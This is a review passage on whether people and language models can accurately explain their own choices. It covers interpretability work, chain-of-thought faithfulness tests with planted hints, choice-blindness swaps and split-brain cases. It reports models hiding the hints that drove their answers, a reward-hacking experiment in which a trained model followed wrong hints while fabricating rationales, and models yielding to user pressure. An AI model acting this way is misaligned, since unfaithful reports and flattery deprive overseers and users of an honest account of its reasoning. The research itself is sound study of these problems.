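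These patterns make up a small part of what the model represents. For a typical concept, only 6 or 7 percent of the variation in its representation lay inside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced this part with the matching part of another concept's representation, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. When they replaced the rest instead, this happened in only 5 percent of trials. A model can therefore represent a concept strongly in a form that has little effect on what it says about that concept.

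To see what depends on the J-space, researchers removed the ten strongest lens patterns at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell to near zero, and the model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But the model could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Performance on math problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

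The J-space accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations. Variance measures how much activations differ, so this figure doesn't show how much of the model's reasoning is hidden. Tasks that use the same fact in different ways give better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

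Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass a result to whatever operation the task requires. Routine work doesn't need such a general format. When the model breaks lines at a regular width, for example, it tracks the number of characters in each line, but the count appears in the J-space only if someone asks for it. The model can then state the count. So a fact can guide behavior without being in reportable form, and a later question can put it into that form. A model that then cites the fact in an explanation may be right that it had the information but wrong about how it used it.

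### The human comparison and its limits

This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's contrast between the contents of thought and the processes behind them. "Spider" is an intermediate result, like the uncle's surname in their example, and knowing either one doesn't reveal how the earlier clue brought it up. Dehaene and Naccache mention a human case closer to the Spanish passage, in which a visual illusion of size can change what people see and say while their hands still move accurately.

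Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that Gurnee and colleagues drew on. It holds that many specialized processes in the brain work outside awareness, and that people become conscious of a piece of information when a "global workspace" makes it available to all these processes. Dehaene and Naccache welcome Gurnee and colleagues' findings as a landmark, but they also list several differences.

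In the brain, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way that Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. They think ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated in the model, although later tests with ambiguous inputs showed the middle layers settling sharply on one interpretation. The J-space also seemed too large, because it can hold about 25 active word patterns, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. Further tests made this gap look smaller, since many of the patterns belonged to one idea and the model kept only about six unrelated words available at once. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the model has no dedicated workspace neurons, little of the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in the brain, no body, and no lasting memory of its conversations.

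The difference in memory between humans and models matters most for self-explanation. Gurnee and colleagues note that human working memory fades within seconds, while a model's attention can retrieve representations from anywhere earlier in the text. A model should therefore be better placed than a person to report what was in its workspace some time ago, but it is less clear whether it does so. Dehaene and Naccache say that the J-space seems to have the same gap as humans between how a system acts and how it says it acts, but add that researchers haven't documented this well enough.

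The lens finds only concepts that a single token can name, and it returns a list of words without the relations between them. An explanation has to show that one concept led to another, which a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't do. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, stresses in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that researchers hope the J-space approximates the model's real cognitive space, but that the two are not the same. He thinks the method has found something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into such results after the fact. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), his commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on another model.

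Gurnee and colleagues also mostly asked models to name things, not to explain why they had done something. Their results show that part of a model's internal state can affect what it reports, but not that the model relies on that part when it could answer more easily from the transcript.

### When a report follows the wording of the prompt

Szeider (2026) gave models such an easier answer in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*. Four leading models of late 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. The models were not told that the task was impossible. With every action, each model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate its discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

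The models could also use a tool described as clearing their internal caches and returning them to a neutral state. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. Szeider reasoned that if the ratings tracked progress on the task, they should stay the same, since there had been none. Instead, they fell by an average of 1.17 points between the use of the tool and the next action. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from "frustrated" and a 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a 3.

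Models might use such a tool when their ratings are unusually high, in which case the ratings would tend to fall anyway. Szeider therefore gave other runs a neutral tool that only checked the system's status. Opus 4.5's ratings fell by 1.48 points after the "reset" and didn't change after the status check. Grok 4's fell by 1.38 points after the "reset" and by 0.57 after the status check. The difference was small and uncertain for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low to begin with. Some models used the neutral tool only about ten times, so the comparison is stronger for the group than for individual models.

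Most of the effect came from the tool's description. When Szeider kept the description but replaced the soothing reply with a plainer one, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. He also told the models that words such as "baseline" were cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings after using the tool. Opus 4.5 stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

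Szeider offers two readings. The models may have written whatever fitted the story in the prompt, with no change in their internal state. Or the description may have changed that state, which they then reported correctly, much as a patient may feel less pain after a sugar pill. The ratings were no guide to progress on the task under either reading, but they are false as reports of an internal state only under the first. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which reading is right. Someone would have to measure the models' activations before and after the "reset" and check whether anything changed apart from the representation of the words themselves.

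## Experiments that plant a cause and see whether it is mentioned

To find out whether a model leaves causes out of its explanations, researchers add a cue that pushes it toward a particular answer. They then take the cases where the answer changed and check whether the model's stated reasons mention the cue. Most of these experiments examine the reasoning trace, but a few examine after-the-fact explanations, like those the shoppers gave in the stocking study.

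### From hidden patterns to written hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this test to reasoning traces in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the answer options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on the question they had to answer. When that option was wrong, accuracy fell by up to 36 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

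In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a wider range of cues on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they gave separate copies of each model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were claims that a Stanford professor favored an option or that the model had chosen it before. Others marked the option with a visual pattern or named it in fake metadata. The most troubling hints were grading code that gave the answer away and a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system. They counted an answer as hint-driven if the model chose the hinted option with the hint and a different one without it.

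Anthropic reports that, averaged over the hint types, Claude mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. For the unauthorized-access hints, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder, a news site, reports rates of 20 percent for Claude and 29 percent for DeepSeek-R1 for the troubling hints as a group, so Claude apparently mentioned the grading code much less often than the unauthorized access. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

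Chen and colleagues suspected that a model would mention hints more often if it relied more on its trace. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult math and coding problems and rewarded it for correct results. The mention rate rose at first, then leveled off at 28 percent on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 20 percent on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

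The same study also tested reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do so on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. Sometimes its reasoning trace supported the right answer until the model abruptly switched to the wrong one, and sometimes the model made up a rationale for the wrong answer. The training gave it no incentive to mention the hint, because the reward depended only on the answer.

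Anthropic acknowledges that these quizzes were contrived and that the models could use the hints without writing out their reasoning. Leaving out what drove the answer may be much harder on a task that a model can solve only by writing out its steps.

### The same test on newer models

Young tested 12 models with public weights on the same six types of hint. He asked 498 questions, both without a hint and with each type of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7 percent of these cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8 percent of its cases, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had reported for it.

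Young offers three reasons for the difference. His hints were more explicit, the company hosting DeepSeek-R1 may have updated it, and his scoring may have been more lenient about what counts as an acknowledgment. Mention rates therefore depend partly on the hint and the scoring, so comparing them across studies is a poor way to tell whether models have improved.

The scoring method made a particularly large difference for the professor hint. Young's main method used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and it counted 53.9 percent of the traces as acknowledging the professor. His alternative method accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor believes" and sent only the rest to a panel of models, which raised the rate to 97.3 percent. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor's opinion but presented the answer as if the model had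 reached it independently.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. By the main method, they did so in only 35.5 percent of cases when the hint was an answer they had supposedly given earlier, but in 79.4 percent when it was an illicitly obtained answer. Model size made little difference.

Models with private weights show a similar spread. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on medical questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. ChatGPT followed the hint in 74 percent of cases, Claude in 80 percent and Gemini in 85 percent. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of the cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

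Outside a quiz, a cue is more likely to be something the model learns about the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with public weights, including the large Chinese models DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue indicated whether the user was liberal or conservative. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference. The cue appeared in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

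Gema and colleagues required the trace to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when the user supplied it, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues also measured the share of all cued answers in which a model followed the preference without recording that decision. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user and tool on this second measure by at most 7 points.

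These rates are weaker evidence about omitted causes than Young's. Gema and colleagues kept only answers that took a stance on questions where the same model had been noncommittal without the cue. Depending on the condition, 43 to 58 percent of these answers matched the user's preference. Since each preference has only two sides, many could have matched by chance. If a cue from a tool had less effect on the answer, the model also had less influence to acknowledge.

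### Explanations requested after the answer

Users often ask a model for its reasons after it has answered, so reasoning traces are only part of the evidence. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. He ran each question with and without a preceding sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded the answer was X, where X was always wrong. He then asked the model why it had chosen X.

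| Model | Rise in answers naming X | Explanations crediting the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

For the first three models, about 22 percent of answers named X even without the expert. The fair mention rate corrects for such answers, but the correction changes little here. The expert's opinion caused roughly three quarters of the answers that agreed with it, so an accurate explainer would have credited the expert in about that share of them.

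Most of Qwen3-8B's mentions of the expert came when it had to justify an answer it hadn't given, so its higher figure doesn't show much more self-knowledge. Eftekharizadeh asked every model to explain answer X, even on questions where it had resisted the expert and chosen something else. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7 percent of those cases, but in only 3.1 percent of the cases where it had followed the expert.

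The models were small, and Eftekharizadeh turned off the Qwen models' reasoning traces. He also cut the explanations off after 48 tokens, about two sentences. Among 8,464 explanations, he found only eight mentions that his automatic count had missed, and seven of those were cut off just before the word for the expert. Longer explanations might have credited the expert more often. The omissions also don't show whether the cue influenced the explanations without being mentioned. Eftekharizadeh investigated that separately by changing the models' internal states.

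### Contradictory reasons without a planted cue

Few users put a false expert opinion in front of their questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting a cue. They asked questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?". One answer should be yes and the other no.

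Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in one of them its reasoning correctly placed India in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it should have answered yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, its stated reason was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but a model that applied the first one consistently would have answered yes to the second question.

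Arcuschin and colleagues compared 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 points.
- The model leaned toward yes or toward no on that whole group of questions, such as those about which book is shorter.
- It did worse on the version where this lean pointed to the wrong answer.

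The suspected cause is the lean itself, which didn't appear in the models' reasons. The table gives the share of pairs that met all three conditions.

| Developer | Share of pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini 13.49%; ChatGPT-4o 0.49%; GPT-4o (August 2024) 0.37% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku 7.42%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 0.45%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.84% without extended reasoning, 0.04% with a short reasoning budget, 0.25% with a long one |
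| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 6.54%; Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.17%; Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 32B 4.50% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training, 3.25%; Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 2.09% |
| DeepSeek | V3 1.23%; R1 0.37% |

The lowest rates may reflect ambiguous pairs rather than bad explanations. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 2 percent of the pairs were ambiguous, more than the share flagged for the best models. But ambiguity cannot explain a rate of 13 percent, and GPT-4o-mini still had a rate of 9 percent on a new set of place comparisons that Arcuschin and colleagues designed to be less open to interpretation.

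Alternatively, the order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls. A model might recall one release date for a film when it reads the first question and a different date when it reads the second. Its explanation could then be accurate, because the wrong date would be its real reason. In the typical model, only the facts changed in about half of the flagged pairs. Faulty recall doesn't explain another 18 percent of the pairs, where the model relied on the same facts but changed its argument, as Gemini did.

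Arcuschin and colleagues could also predict much of Llama 3.3's lean from its activations before it began to reason. This fits the idea that the lean came before the reasons, but they didn't test whether changing the activations would change the answers.

The same researchers looked for gaps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number n for which a certain equation has solutions. After trying one example for n = 2, which failed, it wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upward, but the trace contained no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the model in a new conversation, it called the deduction invalid. The answer was right, so the model may have guessed it, remembered it or worked it out without writing down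 how.

### Incomplete or false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that tests of hint mentions treat an incomplete explanation as a false one. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of operations, so any explanation of a few sentences has to leave most of them out. A trace could omit a hint and still correctly describe other steps that led to the answer.

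Their own tests reproduced the usual result, with small models leaving out the hint in at least 80 percent of hint-driven answers. They then replaced each trace that didn't mention the hint with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had influenced it. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20 percent of these traces, and in one setting for 60 percent.

They also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the trace. Let p(question, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads a given version of the question followed by a given trace. Then:

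direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(plain question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted trace) − p(plain question, original trace)

The "hinted trace" is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint, and here it never mentions the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10 percent with the plain question and the original trace. If it rises to 40 percent when researchers swap in the hinted trace, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points. For professor hints, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. So the hint changed the argument in the trace, which then helped to change the answer.

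Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 responses and a professor hint, the figure approached 90 percent for the small model Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50 percent for two small Llama models. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra responses made little difference in these small models. They conclude that many responses omit the professor because space is limited, not because the model is unable to report the hint.

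The repeated sampling is Zaman and Srivastava's weakest evidence. If every response has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent. But a user normally reads only one response, and 87 percent of responses would still omit the professor. The model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected only 31 percent of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with the three dots on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held, but they report no such check for the indirect effects or the repeated sampling.

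The objection does defeat one common inference, that a trace must have played no part in producing the answer if it leaves out the hint. But the omission still matters, because by Barez and colleagues' standard an explanation has to include the important causes, and a hint that changed the answer is one of them. Someone reading a good argument for B would want to know that the model would have argued for A if the professor had not preferred B. Zaman and Srivastava themselves accept that hint tests are a useful measure of what models report.

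The objection applies less to some results. In the reward-hacking test, some traces supported one answer until the model gave another, so they were not even partial accounts of why it gave that answer. The explanations in Eftekharizadeh's study came after the answer, so they cannot be how the expert influenced it. The reasons in them may have played some part, but in most cases they would not have led to answer X without the expert. The objection also applies less to the pairs in which a model changed its argument, because that finding doesn't depend on whether the model mentioned a hint.

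### How this compares with the human studies

The models seem to behave much like the shoppers. In both cases, something the experimenters can identify shifts the answer, but the person or model gives a conventional reason instead, such as the quality of the knit or a fact about medicine.

The shoppers saw only one arrangement of the stockings, so they had no good way of knowing that position mattered. A model given the sentence "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" still has it in its text when it explains its answer, though it may be unable to identify the sentence's effect. The students who memorized "ocean-moon" before naming a detergent are a closer human parallel, since they knew the words and still often failed to mention them as an influence.

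Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people overlook causes they find implausible also fits the professor hint badly. An expert's opinion is a plausible reason for choosing an answer, so anyone who explains their choice using a general theory of what influences people should think of it. The omission may have more to do with the kind of text a model has learned to write, since explanations of exam answers usually discuss the subject and seldom say that somebody supplied the answer.

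The model experiments that better match the shopper study are those in which no sentence in the prompt states the cause. Turpin's models would have had to detect a pattern in the order of the options, and the models that leaned toward yes or no would have had to compare their answers across many conversations. The human evidence still goes further, because the shoppers denied the influence of position even when the interviewer asked about it directly. The model experiments mostly measured whether models mentioned a cue unprompted, and a model that doesn't mention a hint might still acknowledge it when asked.

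## Experiments that swap the choice being explained

A planted cue can show that an explanation left something out, but the reasons given may still have played some part in the choice. Researchers based mainly at Lund University in Sweden developed a method that swaps the choice before asking for reasons. Any reason that fits only the substituted item can't have played a part in the original choice.

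### A card trick with faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up the photograph she had rejected and explained why she preferred it.

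Two people saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 354 swaps among the other 118 people. They noticed 46 of these, or 13 percent, at the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly direct questions, revealed the trick and let people pick out any photographs they suspected. Even with all these later reports included, people noticed no more than 26 percent of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness".

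The faces were not hard to tell apart, and people noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Inattention doesn't fully explain the missed swaps either. In an earlier version on a computer, people noticed only 37 percent of the swaps, even though eye tracking confirmed that they looked at the faces before and after choosing. In the card experiment, 84 percent of the participants who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them.

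### Reasons for real and swapped choices

For comparison, participants also explained three choices that hadn't been swapped. The two sets of reasons were about equally long, and raters who didn't know which reasons followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. The researchers thought common sense would predict shorter, vaguer and less confident reasons after a swap. People did question their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5 percent of those explanations.

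Some reasons fitted only the face in the participant's hand, as when someone who had chosen a blond woman cited dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice. One person said "because she smiled" about a photograph of a solemn woman, so the original choice still influenced the explanation. Many reasons, such as a "nice face", could have applied to either photograph.

The dark-hair reasons show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. Nisbett and Wilson's comparisons between groups could not show this for any particular person. Johansson and colleagues also consider a more radical reading, in which people routinely make up reasons for their real choices too, and anyone who disagrees has to argue their case.

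The similarity between the two sets of reasons is weak evidence for that reading. A witness who remembers an event and one who guesses may describe it in the same words. A person holding a photograph of the face she chose will also often be right if she just looks at it and names its best feature, but her explanation would then be accurate without being grounded. The similarity does show that a listener can't use confidence or detail to tell a real explanation from an invented one.

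A reason that fits the original face can also be wrong. The participant who mentioned a smile apparently remembered it, but may have chosen the face for some other feature.

### Reversed moral opinions

People choose between two strangers' faces in a few seconds and have little at stake. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same kind of swap with opinions that people might have held for years. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, and the other half rated issues then in the Swedish news.

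Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When the participant turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions of the statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now saw the same rating beside a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them, including two whose statements had been reversed.

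People noticed 41 percent of the reversals at once and 47 percent in all, considerably more than with the faces. They were more likely to notice when they had expressed a strong opinion, though they still missed almost a third of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. People could also easily object without accusing anyone, and those who noticed usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

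Even so, 69 percent of participants missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53 percent clearly argued against their original opinion at least once. The raters who judged these arguments didn't know the original answers, and on average their estimates of a participant's opinion closely followed the reversed rating.

The experimenter's summaries make these results harder to interpret. After a participant read out a reversed statement, the experimenter summed it up by asking, for example, "so you do agree that" the state should be permitted to monitor email. This prevented misunderstandings, but it also meant that someone with no apparent reason to lie had told participants what their own views were. Some participants may have had doubts and deferred to the experimenter. Hall and colleagues think few people concealed such doubts, because those who had accepted a reversal seemed genuinely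 surprised when they learned of the trick.

People may also register a swap without being able to report it, and so keep some trace of their original choice. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a political version of the experiment in Argentina and found that people were less confident in swapped answers even when they didn't notice the swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports signs of covert detection in people's pupils and behavior.

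### Helping people remember the choice

If such traces exist, better questions might bring them out. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students and three swaps per student. After two of the swaps, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for reasons as usual. After the third, the photograph stayed face down while the experimenter interviewed the student about the act of choosing for 17 to 45 minutes.

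The interviewer asked the student to return to the moment of the choice, hear the question again, see the two faces, and describe what happened step by step. She never asked "why". When a student mentioned looking at the face on the right, the interviewer might ask what he had looked at first. Some students described comparing features as in a spot-the-difference puzzle. Others had imagined saying hello to each woman. At the end, the student turned the photograph over.

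Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 percent) with the interview and 16 of 48 (33 percent) without it. These totals include swaps that students identified only in the questioning after the experiment, some with little certainty. Students detected far fewer at the moment they saw the photograph, 8 of 25 with the interview (32 percent) and 5 of 48 without it (10 percent). Counting swaps that they clearly identified soon afterwards raises the figures to 68 and 19 percent. The interview made a large difference on all three measures.

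The description of the method gives 24 swaps with the interview and 46 without, not 25 and 48, but this inconsistency hardly changes the result. A more serious problem is that the interviewer knew which photographs she had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the transcripts contain no hints about the faces, but she could have given hints through her tone or manner, which a transcript would not show.

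They suggest that people in the usual version comment on the photograph in front of them without trying to remember the choice. If so, the interview would work by making them recall the original faces. But it also lasted much longer than the usual version and kept the swapped face out of sight, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were based on reliable memories. The evidence is indirect, because a student who notices the wrong photograph has remembered the face he chose but may still be wrong about why he chose it. The result does show that choice blindness depends partly on how the question is asked, so it can't be a fixed limit on what people know about their choices.

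### People who rate AI responses

Human raters whose preferences help train language models can have the same difficulty. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better AI response in 20 pairs. For four of each person's pairs, the next page showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification.

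Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none. One participant chose a response that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus over one that said Lucifer was itself a planet. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected response for its "specific and accurate information".

| Experiment | Noticed at the time | Noticed, with later reports |
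|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues, moral opinions | 41% | 47% |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, faces, no interview | 10% | 33% |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, faces, interview | 32% | 80% |
| Wu, AI responses | 9% | No figure per swap |

Wu also examined which response each justification described. People who missed the swap more often gave reasons drawn from the response they had really chosen (34.5 percent of all justifications) than from the swapped one (21 percent). Another 35.5 percent were too vague to assign, such as "Good response. I like it", and the remaining 9 percent pointed out the swap.

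Wu takes it as a sign of implicit memory that participants gave reasons from their real choice. A simpler possibility is that some had already decided what to write and barely read the new page. Either way, people can miss a swap without making up a reason to fit it. The exact shares are less certain because language models did the initial sorting, which Wu then checked by hand.

### Telling a model that it chose the other response

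An experimenter can swap a language model's choice without sleight of hand, by misstating it. Wu gave 200 pairs of responses to each of fifteen models, all released in 2024 or 2025. After a model had chosen a response and given its reasons, Wu replied as though it had chosen the other one ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger.

Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 percent. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 objected to the claim in 99 of 100 cases. In the remaining case, it had called response A "unhelpful and repetitive" and chosen B. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as clear and relevant and criticized B for a "confusing tangent".

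Most of the models therefore did far better than the human raters, but their task was easier because their choices and reasons were still in the conversation. Any other model could have caught the error by reading that conversation.

To test how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu had them answer the first question with only a letter. Acceptance of the false claim then rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still objected nearly every time, and one accepted the claim less often. Wu concludes that some models catch the false claim by comparing it superficially with their earlier reasons, while others reread the two responses.

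That may be right, but DeepSeek-R1 could have detected the false claim from the letter alone, so it either failed to use the letter or went along with the user. Asking the model which response it had chosen, before anyone suggested an answer, would help to separate these possibilities. If it named the right response but still defended the other one when told it had preferred that one, it would be deferring to the user.

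Models often deferred when the user applied pressure. In another condition, the user said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, without misstating the model's choice. The median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent across thirteen models. The median excludes the other two because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false claim. A model can change its stated preference this way without being mistaken about what it chose earlier. Many of the same models had reliably corrected the false claim when the user made it calmly, so they could evidently find their earlier choice in the conversation.

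A model can also reject a swapped answer by solving the question again. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two numbers was even, replaced its answer with the wrong one, and let it answer again. It abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, but changed its own correct answer only 8.8 percent of the time. The model didn't need to remember its first answer, since it could check which number was even.

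This check helps less when a question has no clear answer, and the text may then have more influence. On questions about the latitude of cities, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent when the researchers had hidden it. The models Shkolnikov tested likewise gave reasons for whichever choice the conversation contained. The models could have behaved in both ways without access to whatever had produced the first answer.

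### Putting a word in the model's mouth

A better test of such access would keep the text the same and change only the model's earlier internal state. Lindsey did this with Claude models. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in a random word as its reply (a "prefill"). He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The usual answer was that it was an accident.

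They could have done so without remembering anything. A random word looks odd after an unrelated sentence, so a model could reread the exchange and conclude that it wouldn't have said that word. A model can also recognize a longer prefill by its style. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), for example, instructs a model to look for abrupt changes of style and for phrasing it wouldn't naturally choose.

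Lindsey therefore injected the concept of the inserted word while the model processed the original sentence. If the inserted word was "bread", the model now had a representation of bread before the word appeared in its reply. Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to disown the word and more likely to claim it had meant to say it.

Injecting a random other word didn't have the same effect across 50 pairs of sentences and words, so the disturbance alone didn't cause the effect. When Lindsey injected the matching concept only during the later question about whether the word was an accident, the model disowned the word about as often as before. The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, but many of the other Claude models showed it to some degree.

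As in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's judgment must have depended partly on its earlier activations. Neither Wu's experiment nor the human swaps could show this. It is less clear whether the model consulted a stored intention. The injection also changed how the model represented the sentence, so if the model rechecked whether "bread" suited the sentence, it might have found that it did. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and consulting an earlier plan. He also counts a reply as accepting the word if the model first claimed it and then backed down, which makes the effect look somewhat larger.

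When Opus 4.1 did claim to have meant an inserted word, it also explained why the word had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it. In the other, the model stood by a plausible-sounding explanation. Its claim to have meant the word depended on a real feature of its internal state, which Lindsey had put there. But Lindsey had picked the word at random, so the model's explanation of where it came from was invented.

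## Cases where the mechanism is known: split brains and mental arithmetic

Swapping a photograph shows that an explanation is wrong, but not what caused the original choice. In a few cases, researchers know more about the cause. Some patients have had surgery to cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, which limits the information that reaches the half that controls speech. In language models, researchers can trace part of the computation behind a sum and compare it with the model's account of how it added.

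### The shovel and the chicken shed

Surgeons sometimes relieve epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibers that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, each hemisphere receives images only from the opposite side of the patient's view. Each hemisphere also controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left can produce speech. If researchers flash a picture on the left, the patient says he saw nothing, yet he can point to a matching object with his left hand.

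In *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a test that he and Joseph LeDoux gave a split-brain patient. They showed him a bird's foot on the right and a snow scene on the left, then asked him to point to a related picture with each hand. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel, he replied at once that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

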